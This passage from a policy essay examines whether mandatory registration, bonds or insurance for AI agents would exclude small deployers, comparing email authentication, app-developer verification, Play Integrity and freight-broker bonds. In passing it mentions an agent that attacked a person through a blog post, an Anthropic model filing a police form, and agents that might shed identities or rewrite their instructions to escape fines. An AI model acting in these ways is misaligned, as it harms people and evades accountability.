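Many organisations moved to hosted email because it was easier. Utrecht University ran its own mail system for staff while its students used Gmail, until it decided in 2018 to move both groups to Microsoft. It wanted a common platform and also cited security, according to *Heads in the Clouds* (2021). DNSArchive suggests that most small businesses use the email that comes with their website.

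#### How much authentication can explain

Authentication does cause some genuine mail to be lost. If the choir's secretary forwards mail from an old address to Outlook, the forwarding server isn't on the original sender's SPF list, so a genuine message can fail the SPF check. One customer, who had forwarded mail this way for more than 20 years, commented under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* that a message needed to collect event tickets never arrived. The customer blamed Microsoft's new rules but gave no proof.

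But the mandates came too late to explain most of the concentration. Henze, Sanford and Hohlfeld (2017) already described a shift to a few cloud companies. In Liu and colleagues' data, the share of domains running their own mail server had fallen by about a third by June 2021, before Google required any authentication.

Voluntary authentication was spreading during some of the same years. Earlier surveys cited in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records on about 37% and later 54% of the million most popular domains. The work of setting it up may have put off a few operators, but publishing the records is mostly a one-time job, while blocklist problems can recur at any time.

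Enforcement since 2024 may have added some pressure. Berezin's figures imply that the share of domains with their own server fell by an average of about 2.2 percentage points a year, but it fell faster in the 30 days before his July 2026 count, by half a point. One month is too short to establish a trend. Authentication probably explains a small part of the concentration, and no study has separated the effects of convenience, reputation scores and blocked addresses.

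### Private chokepoints instead of a price

Broughel thinks charging a penny per message would have ended spam without anyone having to tell it apart from ordinary mail. Spammers can send ten million messages because each one costs them nothing. But nobody could collect the penny, since email runs on an open protocol and much spam comes from hijacked machines, whose owners would get the bill. Schemes in which senders put up money, such as the Bonded Sender programme, remained optional. Instead, the few companies that handle most inboxes came to control which mail gets through, and they learned to filter out spam.

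He expects a charge to be easier to collect from agents, because their transactions already pass through payment processors and computing providers. At a penny an order, the neighbour would pay two cents a year for two pairs of shoes, while a fraudster would pay $100,000 for ten million attempts. The fee has no fixed part, so it would give large AI providers no advantage of scale. But it would miss harms that involve no payment, and the part collected through computing providers would miss a model that runs on its owner's computer. Shops also couldn't tell from the fee which orders are fraudulent, so they would probably keep filtering too.

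If many shops relied on the same few companies to do that filtering, one bad score could keep the neighbour's agent out of all those shops. Shops have a reason to correct such mistakes because they lose sales, but they may never learn of a mistake if the filter discards the request before it reaches them.

Moving to a larger host would not fully protect her. Google warns in its guidelines that everyone who sends mail from a shared internet address shares its reputation. If a hosting company signed for thousands of agents with one key, a fraudulent customer could likewise damage the reputation of honest ones.

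Gamba and colleagues also see a parallel in who writes the rules. The standards for getting mail delivered are shaped by an industry forum that restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings private. They warn that the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees Anthropic's protocol, is governed by a board of platform companies and gives users' organisations no formal standing on it. Web Bot Auth is more open, because anyone can take part in the IETF's work. But if a law copied email's system and required every agent to sign its requests, the neighbour could comply for little more than the price of a domain, and a shop could still turn her agent away without telling her why.

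## What happened when app developers had to be approved?

An email provider can hide the choir's message from its own users, but it can't stop the choir from writing to people who use another service. Phone makers have more power because they can decide which software a phone will run. In September 2026, Google began to require identity checks for Android developers, which is the closest parallel so far to a mandatory agent identity. It is too early to know how many small developers will drop out as a result. Apple has controlled iPhone apps for much longer, and most of the damage to competition there seems to have come from its control over distribution and payments, not from requiring developers to identify themselves.

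### Stores, signatures and devices

Suppose a volunteer writes a free app that shows local bus times. A store that reviews apps can refuse to carry it. She would then lose that store's customers, but she could still offer the app elsewhere if phones accept software from other sources.

Android has always required developers to sign their apps with a private key. The phone checks that later updates were signed with the same key, so nobody else can issue a fake update. But developers could create the key themselves without telling anyone their name.

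Under the strictest control, a device blocks software unless the device's maker recognises the signature. If Apple or Google recognises only verified developers' keys, the volunteer can't avoid verification by changing stores.

### Apple's checks and Apple's prices

Developers pay Apple $99 a year and prove who they are. Companies also supply a D-U-N-S number, an identifier issued by the business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet. Apple waives the fee for nonprofits, schools and government bodies that distribute only free apps. If the volunteer didn't pay, she could still put the bus app on her own iPhone, but it would stop working after seven days.

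What she gets for her $99 depends on the device. On a Mac, she can send her software to Apple for notarisation, an automated check for malicious code, and then sell it from her own website without paying Apple a commission. Mac users can also override the block on software that Apple hasn't notarised. On an iPhone, in most countries, she has to use the App Store, where Apple reviews every app and takes up to 30% of digital sales. The major legal battles have been about the iPhone, although Mac and iPhone developers go through the same identity check.

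#### Epic v. Apple

In August 2020 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, added its own payment option to the iPhone version to avoid Apple's commission. Apple removed the game the same day. It also moved to close the developer accounts behind Unreal Engine, Epic's software for building games, which many other studios use. A judge let Apple keep Fortnite out but stopped it from closing the Unreal accounts, which Epic had not used to break any rules.

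Apple defended its control of the iPhone as a security measure. In her 2021 judgment, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that unrestricted distribution would probably make iPhones less secure. But she also found that Apple could review an app and then hand it back to the developer to distribute elsewhere. Epic still lost its federal antitrust claims, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that result in 2023, partly because Epic hadn't shown how Apple would be paid for its technology under that arrangement.

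Epic won a court order that let developers point customers to other ways to pay. In January 2024 Apple responded with a commission of up to 27% on those purchases and a full-screen warning about leaving the app. The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025. The evidence included internal messages in which staff favoured wording because it sounded scary. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but ruled that Apple could charge some commission, and sent the case back to the lower court to decide how much.

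#### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones since March 2024. Apple may still protect the phone's integrity, but only with strictly necessary and proportionate measures. It chose a version of notarisation in which software and staff check apps for malware, fraud and basic functioning. In 2025 it notarised Hot Tub, a pornography app, while insisting that it would never carry the app in its own store. Apple can evidently check an app's safety without applying its own store's content standards.

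The commercial terms were harder to separate from the safety checks. Apple charged €0.50 a year for each installation above the first million. At first, anyone who wanted to open an app store had to provide a €1 million letter of credit, which Apple justified as a guarantee that the store could support its users and developers. To distribute apps from its own website, a developer needed two years of membership in good standing and an app with more than a million installations in the EU, a threshold that an honest newcomer couldn't meet however safe its software was.

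In March 2024 Apple closed the account Epic needed for its European store. It called Epic untrustworthy and cited public criticism by Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney. Apple restored the account within days, after the European Commission asked for an explanation. The Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for restricting what developers could tell customers about cheaper offers, and Apple appealed. MacPaw, a software company, closed its European iPhone store in February 2026 and blamed complex business terms that were still changing.

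#### Apple's security figures

In a 2021 paper, Apple cited Nokia's finding that Android devices had 15 to 47 times as many malware infections as iPhones. Apple later reported that in 2024 it stopped more than $2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions, closed 146,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns and rejected 139,000 developer enrolments.

iPhones differ from Android phones in other ways, such as how quickly they get security updates, so Nokia's ratio doesn't measure the effect of app review. The transaction total includes purchases with stolen cards, which a register of developers wouldn't catch. The account figures are more to the point. They suggest that a lot of dishonest people do apply, but Apple doesn't publish how many honest developers it turned away by mistake or how many banned ones came back under another name.

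### Android developer verification

Android phones have long let their owners "sideload" apps, meaning install them from outside an official store. On 25 August 2025, Google announced that the developers of those apps would have to verify their identities too. The rule applies to certified devices, which ship with Google's services. F-Droid says these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China (The Hacker News, *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries*, 2026).

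*A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) compared the rule to an ID check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags. Google would confirm who the developer is without reviewing the app, which in the terms used for agents is identity without certification.

Google asks developers for their legal name, address, email address and phone number, and sometimes for government ID, according to its programme page, *Elevating Android security to keep it open and safe*. Organisations must add a D-U-N-S number and verify their website. Developers then prove that they own each app by uploading a copy signed with their private key. Those who don't already have a Google Play account also pay a $25 fee, according to OpenNET's *C января 2027 года начнётся повсеместное внедрение обязательной верификации разработчиков Android-приложений* (2026).

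#### Google's malware figures

Frey justified the plan with an analysis that found over 50 times more malware from internet-sideloaded sources than on Google Play. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) raised the figure to over 90 times. Google did not explain how it calculated either number. "More malware" could mean more malicious files or a higher rate per installation. The ratio may have grown because Google Play had less malware, sideloaded sources had more, or Google counted differently.

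Even an exact ratio wouldn't show how much registration would reduce malware, because the rule targets people who return under a new name after Google removes their app, and neither figure measures them separately. Google introduced verification on its own store in 2023, and Frey writes that it helped to stop fraud there, but she gives no before-and-after numbers. Criminals may also buy somebody else's identity. In 2023, Kaspersky, a security company, found Google Play developer accounts for sale at $60 to $200, though most of those offers predated the stricter checks.

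The fraud is real. Google chose Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand to go first because fraudulent apps were a particular problem there. Brazil's banking federation and the Indonesian and Thai digital ministries welcomed the plan.

#### Why F-Droid objects

F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps, is about 15 years old and holds around 3,800 apps, according to heise online's *F-Droid*. Its team checks an app's public source code, builds the app from that code and usually signs the result with F-Droid's own key, so F-Droid doesn't need to know who wrote it. Users can trust the app because they know which code went into it, even if they know the programmer only by a nickname.

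Google's rule fits this arrangement badly. Suppose the volunteer offers her bus app on Google Play under her own signature, while F-Droid offers its own build under a different one. Marc Prud'hommeaux, an F-Droid board member, says in Slashdot's *Android, Epic, and What's Really Behind Google's 'Existential' Threat to F-Droid* that Google wants only one signature for each app, which would break F-Droid's version. F-Droid also says it can't take over the identity of other people's apps or make volunteers register with Google.

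Google has made some of this easier. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) describes tools that let a store register apps for a developer who gives permission, and Google has published a guide for apps on open-source stores. But neither helps if the volunteer refuses to give Google her name or if a useful app's developer stopped answering email years ago. OpenClaw's maintainers would face a similar problem if they tried to register on their users' behalf under the June draft of the AI AGENT Act.

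#### The Keep Android Open campaign

Keep Android Open's *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026) is an open letter from 54 organisations, including the Free Software Foundation, the Tor Project and the browser company Brave. It argues that small teams and volunteers will find the paperwork harder to handle than large firms will, and that sanctions could keep developers in some countries from registering. Activists who can't safely give their names would have to stop distributing their apps or take that risk.

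The letter also complains that a developer whom Google suspends could lose every route to users, including stores Google doesn't run, and that Google would learn what its competitors are building. EFF points out that Google announced the plan while fighting a court order, won by Epic, that required it to stop punishing developers who use rival stores. A campaigner quoted by Slashdot suspects that registration is Google's fallback in case the courts make it open up its store, though there is no direct evidence for this.

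Johnson (2026), in *Developer Verification*, writes for LineageOS, a volunteer-made version of Android that signed the petition against the rule. But he thinks fraud can be a real problem while control over developers is a convenient side effect of Google's response to it. This seems right, though a good motive wouldn't reduce Google's control.

#### Concessions

Google has softened the plan since 2025. A student or hobbyist can open a free account with just an email address and share apps with a limited number of devices. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google raised the limit from 20 devices to 50 in November 2026. The volunteer could share the bus app with her family and friends, but not with a whole town.

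People who want to install an unregistered app can use what Google calls the advanced flow. They turn on an option in the developer settings, authenticate, restart the phone and wait 24 hours, after which they can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The wait is meant to stop scammers who keep victims on a call and talk them through an installation, and it would probably prevent many of those scams.

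She can skip the wait by installing the app from a computer with Android Debug Bridge, a tool for developers. Apps that a company installs on phones it manages don't need registration either, according to *Let's talk security* (Forsythe, 2025).

Keep Android Open complains that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without releasing a new version of Android. Google can therefore withdraw the option whenever it wants.

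### What has happened since enforcement began

Google first announced that the rule would cover every app on certified devices in the four countries. When it took effect there on 30 September 2026, it covered only apps from seven stores: Google Play and those of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. From January 2027 it will apply to the same seven stores worldwide, and over the following months to every other source of apps.

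There has been little visible disruption so far. "Apparently, nothing exploded", according to the Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026). But the people with the most to lose mostly distribute apps outside those seven stores, and the rule hasn't reached them yet. F-Droid was still operating in late September and about to release its biggest update in ten years, according to *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026). That is only weak evidence against the warning that registration would end the project in its present form.

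Google's best evidence is that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installations worldwide, so most phone owners will probably notice nothing. This doesn't show that most developers have registered, because popular apps dominate the count. If one app has 99,000 installations and a hundred hobby apps have ten each, registering only the popular app covers 99% of installations but leaves out 100 of the 101 apps. A government that measured an agent register by the share of transactions it covered could overlook hobbyists in the same way.

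Android enthusiasts remain unhappy. In an Android Authority poll earlier in 2026, 82% of respondents called the advanced flow overkill or said it made Android less open. These self-selected readers of an Android news site aren't typical phone owners, but they are the sort of people who sideload apps.

### Checking the device as well as the developer

Android developer verification checks who made an app. Other systems check what software a device is running, which is closer to checking which model an agent runs.

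#### Web Environment Integrity

In July 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website ask for proof that a visitor's browser and device were genuine. The browser would request a signed token from an "attester", such as the maker of the operating system, and pass it to the site. The engineers hoped to help sites detect bots, fake advertising clicks and cheating in games.

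Mozilla and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers objected that sites could use the tokens to refuse unusual browsers or operating systems. The engineers had foreseen this and suggested that browsers could withhold the token for a small percentage of visitors to each site, so that a site refusing everyone without one would also lose some ordinary visitors. Critics doubted that this safeguard would survive, since the sites most worried about bots would want a token every time. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and planned a narrower tool for media embedded in Android apps.

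#### Play Integrity

Android apps already have a similar check, called Play Integrity. When a customer opens a banking app, the app can request a verdict through Google's software on the phone. Google assesses the phone, partly using evidence from the phone's security hardware, and returns a signed verdict on whether it is a genuine device running a certified version of Android. The bank decides how its server responds to the verdict.

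GrapheneOS is a version of Android with extra protection against hacking, but Google doesn't certify it. A phone running it fails Play Integrity's standard device check even with every security update installed, while a certified phone that hasn't been updated for years can pass. GrapheneOS also fails the stricter level, which on newer versions of Android requires a security update from the past year. Its developers publish instructions for recognising the system directly through the phone's hardware. A few apps have followed them, but each bank has to decide whether to add this check.

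Johnson explains that developer verification, which checks who made an app, won't affect LineageOS users because LineageOS doesn't include Google's services and isn't required to install the verifier. But apps that rely on Play Integrity can still block these users because of their operating system, so they could lose access to a banking app, for example.

A shop that demanded proof of which model an agent runs could make the same mistake as the banks. If the neighbour modified her model to make it harder to trick with planted instructions, it would no longer match the shop's list of approved models, while a large provider's older, more easily tricked model might pass. Someone would have to add her modified model to the list, and a shop has little reason to do that for one customer.

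### Which harms came from identity?

Apple and Google make the phone operating systems, run the main app stores and earn commission from them. An agent register could be run by a public agency that does none of these things. Agent identity would therefore be unlikely to cause some of the harms that app developers faced, but others come with almost any register.

| Harm to developers | Main cause | Could an agent register cause it? |
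|---|---|---|
| Loss of anonymity | Identity | Yes, though it could keep names confidential |
| Exclusion because of sanctions or missing documents | Identity | Yes |
| Trouble for shared projects with no single owner | Identity tied to each app | Yes, if projects had to register for their users |
| High commissions and limits on other ways to pay | Control of the store and payments | Only if its operator also controlled sales or payments |
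| Rejection of lawful software for its content | Control of the store | Not if it recorded only who is responsible |
| A competitor learns about new products early | A rival runs the register | Yes, if a large provider or platform ran it |
| One suspension closes every route to users | Identity combined with control of the device | Yes, if every shop had to consult the same register |

The Mac is the best evidence that identity checks don't have to come with the commercial harms. Mac developers give Apple their names and pay it $99 a year, which some volunteers resent, but they can sell directly to customers and keep the money. On the iPhone, Apple used the same kind of account as leverage in a dispute over payments.

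The last row is the most worrying for agents. Today, if a shop refuses the neighbour's agent, she loses access only to that shop. No one can block an agent everywhere, as a phone can reject an app wherever it comes from. A law that made every shop and bank refuse unregistered agents would create that single point of control, even if the government ran the register and charged nothing. The neighbour would then need a quick way to appeal a suspension much more than a low fee.

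Android should provide better evidence in 2027, when verification will also apply to F-Droid and to volunteers who share apps from their own websites. Researchers could count how many of F-Droid's roughly 3,800 apps can no longer be installed the normal way, how many new apps F-Droid adds each month, and how many developers accept a limit of 50 devices. Google could help by publishing how many applicants it rejects and why.

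## Would bonds or compulsory insurance shut out small deployers?

A shop harmed by an AI agent may find the agent's deployer on a register but learn that the deployer can't pay for the harm. Some proposals would therefore require deployers to post a bond or buy insurance as well as register. Most small businesses could probably afford a modest bond, but it would cost a hobbyist more than the agent is worth to them. A bond large enough to deter carelessness would also be too expensive for many small businesses.

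### Why people who can't pay take too little care

Someone who can't pay for the harm they cause is "judgment-proof", because a court can't collect money they don't have. In Shavell's model (*The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986), a person with $30,000 treats an accident that costs others $100,000 exactly like one that costs $30,000, because she loses everything she has in either case.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm in a year, and its deployer could cut the chance to 0.5% by spending $3,000 on supervision. That would prevent $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if she must pay for any harm and can lose at most A dollars, where A is no more than $1 million, supervision saves her only

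0.005 × A

A deployer with $100,000 to lose saves $500 through supervision that costs $3,000, so she has no financial reason to pay for it. Supervision pays for itself only if she has more than $600,000 to lose.

The threshold is lower under a negligence rule, which makes the deployer pay only if she was careless. Supervision then removes her entire 1% risk of having to pay, which saves her 0.01 × A on average, so it is worth the money once she has more than $300,000 to lose. A deployer with $100,000 is below the threshold under either rule.

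The person with $30,000 also has little reason to insure voluntarily against a $100,000 liability. If she bought full cover, seven-tenths of her premium would pay for losses she would never have had to bear. Shavell concludes that people with few assets may rationally go without insurance.

#### Asset rules and insurance rules

A government could admit only deployers who own enough to pay for the harm their agents might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such a rule also excludes people whose activity does more good than harm. Suppose the deployer with $100,000 takes no care and gains $15,000 a year from her agent. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so society is better off if she keeps the agent, but a rule requiring $1 million in assets would force her to stop.

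In Shavell's model, the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm. People whose assets fall slightly short of the full harm still have almost the right incentives, so letting them in does little damage and permits some worthwhile activity. In the model, a requirement is justified only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when people take no care. For agents that buy shoes, the gain probably exceeds the harm, so the best asset requirement would be zero.

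Compulsory insurance can do better if the insurer can see how careful the deployer is. Leaving aside its own costs, the insurer could charge $10,000 for full cover without supervision and $5,000 with it. The neighbour would then spend $3,000 on supervision to save $5,000, and she could keep her agent without owning $1 million. The rule would still exclude anyone who couldn't raise the premium. That is most likely when the benefit of an activity isn't money, as with driving, which is Shavell's example, or the neighbour's agent, which only saves her time. A company can borrow against its expected profits to pay the premium.

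If an insurer can't see how carefully a deployer supervises her agent, her premium will be the same whether she supervises it or not, and with full cover she loses nothing by being careless. Requiring deployers to hold a minimum level of assets may then work better than compulsory insurance. Insurers could well have this problem with self-run agents, because a deployer can rewrite her agent's instructions in a minute and the insurer wouldn't know unless she sent it the agent's records. A hosting company could supply records for thousands of agents at once, so insurers might prefer to deal with hosts.

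Shavell notes that these requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's likely victims are its own customers, because customers can take the risk into account before they buy. If a travel agency's clients know how risky its AI agent is, that is a reason for the agency's bond to protect the airline first and the clients second.

### What a surety bond costs

A surety bond is a guarantee from another company, the surety. It works as follows.

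1. The deployer applies, and the surety checks her finances and record.
2. If the surety accepts her, she pays a yearly premium, usually a small percentage of the bond's amount. A surety that doubts her finances may also ask for collateral, such as cash that it holds until the bond ends.
3. If her agent causes harm that the bond covers, the injured party sends a claim to the surety, which pays valid claims up to the bond's amount.
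4. The surety then demands its money back from the deployer.

An insurer normally bears the loss itself, whereas a surety tries to recover it from the deployer who bought the bond. If a deployer with $100,000 buys a $600,000 bond without collateral, the surety can recover only $100,000 from her, so she has no more to lose than before. Such a bond makes agents safer mainly if sureties turn away careless applicants or charge them more.

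Good price data come from American freight brokers, who match shippers with truckers. A broker usually collects the shipper's payment and passes on the trucker's share, and must carry a bond that protects truckers if the broker fails to pay them. In 2012 Congress raised the required bond from $10,000 to $75,000. *Registration and Financial Security Requirements for Brokers of Property and Freight Forwarders* (2015), from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), includes comments on the premiums brokers paid. The last two columns below are calculated from those premiums, and the $600,000 bond matches the threshold in the supervision example.

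| Applicant | Yearly premium, $10,000 bond | Yearly premium, $75,000 bond | Premium as a share of $75,000 | A $600,000 bond at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werner, a large trucking company | $77 | $338 | 0.45% | about $2,700 |
| An anonymous broker, after shopping around | Not stated | $1,300 | 1.7% | $10,400 |
| Sue Cuthbertson, a small broker | $900 | $3,500 | 4.7% | $28,000 |

Cuthbertson paid ten times as much as Werner for the same protection. Werner explained that a surety sets its price partly by the applicant's financial strength, and suggested that firms charged high premiums may be the ones truckers need protection from. But a surety may also charge a new, honest firm more because it has no record. One company first quoted the anonymous broker $3,500 and later offered $1,300, so bargaining can also affect the price.

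At Cuthbertson's rate, the neighbour, who buys two pairs of shoes a year, would pay $1,750 per pair on top of the price of the shoes. A travel agency with 10,000 bookings a year would pay 35 cents per booking. This is the fixed-cost problem again, except that the weaker applicant also pays a higher rate.

A large firm may not need a surety. Brokers can put $75,000 into a trust instead, which costs a rich company little more than some interest. Under the kind of insurance rule that Shavell studied, a company's own assets count towards the required amount, so Meta would buy no cover. Meta would still have to pay for the harm its agents caused, but it would avoid a surety's overheads and the extra charge for weak credit.

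### What happened to freight brokers

The higher bond took effect on 1 October 2013. FMCSA counted 21,375 active brokers that September and 13,839 in December, a fall of 35%. By December 2014 the number had risen to 15,471, recovering about a fifth of the loss.

The same law required freight forwarders, who organise shipments and take responsibility for delivering them, to post a bond for the first time. Their number fell by 61%, from 2,351 to 925, and had recovered only to 1,208 a year later. Forwarders may be the better guide to what an agent bond would do, since agent deployers, like forwarders before the law, have never had to post one.

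These figures probably overstate how many working businesses closed. Burroughs, of the Transportation Intermediaries Association (TIA), a brokers' trade group that had supported the increase, argued that the register was out of date and listed many long-inactive brokers (CCJ's *Thousands of brokers lose authority but is it due to bond increase*). According to Heavy Duty Trucking, brokerage had never been a major source of income for the departing companies, which handled only a small share of the nation's freight. That small share is reassuring about the supply of trucking but provides little evidence about exclusion, because small brokers barely affect a measure weighted by freight, just as hobby apps barely affect Google's count of installations.

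The number of brokers rose by 1,653 during 2014, with a decline in only one week, according to Supply Chain Digital's *One year after the freight broker bond increase*, whose author also writes for a company that sells bonds. TIA later told Transport Topics that the authorities were awarding as many broker licences as before the bond increase. But some of the new brokers were trucking companies, which the 2012 law required to get a licence and a bond even if they brokered freight only occasionally, so the recovery doesn't show that the small brokers came back.

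#### Did the surviving brokers gain?

The Association of Independent Property Brokers and Agents (AIPBA) predicted that most brokers would leave and that the few large survivors would charge shippers more. It asked FMCSA to exempt the whole industry. Of 80 responses, 52 supported the request and 26 opposed it.

FMCSA refused, saying it had no power to cancel a law that Congress had passed. It also found no evidence that the bond had raised prices, noting that AIPBA itself reported lower rates. But AIPBA's complaint was about truckers' rates, and a broker earns the difference between what the shipper pays and what the trucker receives, so lower pay for truckers could mean higher profits for brokers. Because neither side measured that difference, we can't infer much about entrenchment from the case, although it is good evidence that a bond can remove small firms from a register.

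Small brokers then made a narrower request, for a five-year exemption for firms with revenues below $15.01 million (Federal Register's *Registration and Financial Security Requirements for Brokers of Property and Freight Forwarders* (2020)). FMCSA refused this too, in December 2021. The brokers also complained that unlicensed dispatch services competed with them without posting a bond (FreightWaves' *FMCSA to consider small brokers’ security bond exemption request*). Deployers who post a bond for their agents could complain of the same thing if shops kept admitting agents without one.

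#### Did truckers get paid?

The old $10,000 bond was too small. TIA cited an American Trucking Associations study in which the bond had satisfied only 13% of truckers' claims against brokers. SFAA, the surety companies' trade association, describes court cases in which claims exceeded the bond and the surety paid the full bond amount to the court to divide among the claimants.

The new bond offers unpaid truckers up to seven and a half times as much as the old one. SFAA says its members' losses show that the bond serves its purpose, but no one seems to have compared fraud before and after the increase. Non-payment by brokers continued, and in 2023 FMCSA proposed further rules because of it (Holland & Knight, 2023). The proposed rules covered immediate suspension of brokers and required the assets behind a bond to be easy to turn into cash (FMCSA).

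Some small firms benefited from the bond. A drivers' association told FMCSA that owner-operators, who often drive their own trucks, were more willing to accept loads from brokers they didn't know if a bond guaranteed payment. An unknown broker could therefore win business that would otherwise go to a better-known one. A start-up's bond might reassure a cautious airline in the same way, though an airline that knew the average claim was $50 would gain little from a $75,000 bond.

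### Bonded Sender, an optional bond

Broker bonds are compulsory, but email had an optional bond in the early 2000s. IronPort, which made email equipment, ran a programme called Bonded Sender for companies that sent mail in bulk. A company posted money as a bond, and participating mailbox providers, including Microsoft's Hotmail from 2004, let its messages past some of their filters. If recipients complained too often, IronPort deducted money from the bond. Return Path later took over the programme and turned it into a paid certification service.

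The programme didn't exclude the choir, because receivers still accepted mail from senders without a bond. It deducted money from bonds based on complaints, without requiring proof of loss, so the bond worked more like a fine than like compensation. An optional bond for agents could help a start-up build trust without keeping out the neighbour, as long as shops continued to judge agents without bonds on their conduct. If most shops admitted only bonded agents, deployers would in practice need a bond even though the law didn't require one.

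### Bonds and capital for AI agents

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a three-tier registry. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration makes it a legal object with defined attributes and gives the people behind it some legal protection, to encourage them to join. Full registration also requires them to post a surety bond through a smart contract (a blockchain program that can hold and pay out money automatically) and adopt a dispute-resolution agreement that both people and software can read.

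The neighbour could stop at the first tier, which would cost her little. She would have a problem only if shops or payment companies required the third. Her costs would then depend on whether a surety backed the smart contract. If she had to lock up the whole $75,000 herself, she would need to have that much available, and she would lose $3,750 a year in interest at 5%, which is close to Cuthbertson's premium.

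Werbach also lists limited liability as an incentive to register. This could recreate the judgment-proof problem, because a deployer whose personal savings are protected has less to lose. The bond would offset this for agents in the top tier. For other agents, Werbach would let courts set aside limited liability in some cases.

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan wants a human to remain responsible for every agent, and she wants the responsible party to show financial backing that matches what the agent may do. Her scheme borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones and trucking companies, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*.

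#### Agents that nobody controls

Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, ask whether untethered agents should own money that a court could take. These are agents for which no human or company can be held responsible. They describe the essay as an exploratory test, not a recommendation. For the idea to work, they say, the agent needs a lasting identity and must value money, and a legal system must be able to seize that money.

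Each condition is uncertain. An agent could drop its legal identity after causing harm and continue under another, or change its own instructions so that fines no longer matter to it. An agent that values money might treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule. Cowen and Pearson are more confident that capital could compensate victims, since that requires only that the money exists and a court can reach it.

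They would enforce the requirement through the businesses an agent needs. Companies that rent out computing power could demand credentials, and anyone who dealt with an unregistered agent could become liable for what it did. Broughel calls the required capital an "admission fee to the legitimate economy".

The neighbour answers for her agent, so it isn't untethered. But a shop that feared liability would want proof of that, so she would have to register too. The check on rented computing power would affect a start-up that rents a server, but not the neighbour, because her model runs on her own computer. The deployers who are hardest to trace could therefore avoid the rule most easily.

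An untethered agent could also pay a poor person to open an account for it. Victims could sue that person but would recover little. Cowen and Pearson mention that nobody would want to close this loophole by denying accounts to people with little money. A capital requirement for agents raises the same difficulty, because an untethered agent can hire a human sponsor if having one is enough to avoid the requirement, but requiring every sponsor to be rich would exclude the neighbour.

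They leave open how much capital an agent should hold. A high requirement acts like a tax and pushes activity elsewhere. They compare it to making American banks hold 80% capital, which would send much of their lending to less regulated companies. They suggest insurance as a substitute, just as drivers buy insurance instead of having to own enough to pay for a five-car pile-up.

### Who would insure an agent?

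Insurers began to treat AI separately from other business risks in 2025. That November, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A small firm may therefore need to check whether its ordinary liability policy still covers its agent.

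Others sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, which works with underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market, began offering policies for losses from AI errors in 2025. It assesses a system before covering it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched the same year with a standard for agents called AIUC-1. The company combines insurance with a certificate that depends on an outside audit and tests of the agent.

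These insurers designed their products for businesses. A start-up that runs an open-weight model could in principle qualify, because an insurer can test the complete agent no matter who trained the model. The start-up would need to keep records and tell the insurer about important changes, and frequent fine-tuning could mean frequent tests. A hobbyist would have more trouble, because an audit could cost far more than her agent's errands are worth, and she couldn't keep a certificate valid if she changed the agent every week. Home insurance is unlikely to help, since its liability cover is usually for injuries and damaged property, not for a shop's lost sales.

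Liability without insurance can also discourage careful deployers. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability could keep people from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. A duty to buy insurance could exclude some deployers altogether. If it took effect before any insurer sold cover to individuals, the neighbour could not comply, while a company with enough assets to count as its own insurer could carry on as before.

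## Which designs keep traceability without shutting out small deployers?

A rule can make agents traceable without requiring insurance, a certificate or a special chip, and it doesn't have to cover every agent. Several designs would reduce the burden on small deployers, though most would leave some harm untraced. A problem with all of them is that people can easily replace an identity that was easy to get.

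### Asking for identity only for risky actions

Hadfield and colleagues want identity checks for agents to depend on the activity, as they do for people, who show identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash for a sandwich. Checks would be stricter for agents opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. The lighter version of Arbel and colleagues' scheme would cover finance, health care and critical infrastructure, as well as activities such as driving, where an agent can hurt strangers. Under either proposal, the neighbour could probably use OpenClaw to buy shoes without registering.

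Such a rule would often add little work, because the bank already knows who owns the account. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's actions on services like this are attributable to the user by default. The bank would mainly need to record that an agent gave the instruction.

But some harmful actions would stay untraced. A list built around money and dangerous materials would not include publishing a blog post, as the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did, or filling in a police form, as Anthropic's model did. Operators could also stay just below a threshold. If identity were compulsory for transfers above $5,000, an agent could send $4,900 five times, so the limit should apply to the total over a month or more. And regulators could abuse the list by adding actions until it covered nearly everything an agent does.

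### Exempting small deployers

A volume exemption would spare deployers whose agents carry out few tasks. Suppose a law exempts deployers with up to 1,000 tasks a year, and compliance costs everyone else $50,000. A company with a million tasks could use 1,000 false identities to pose as small deployers. If each identity costs $1, the company spends $1,000 and saves a net $49,000. The scheme saves money as long as each identity costs less than $50.

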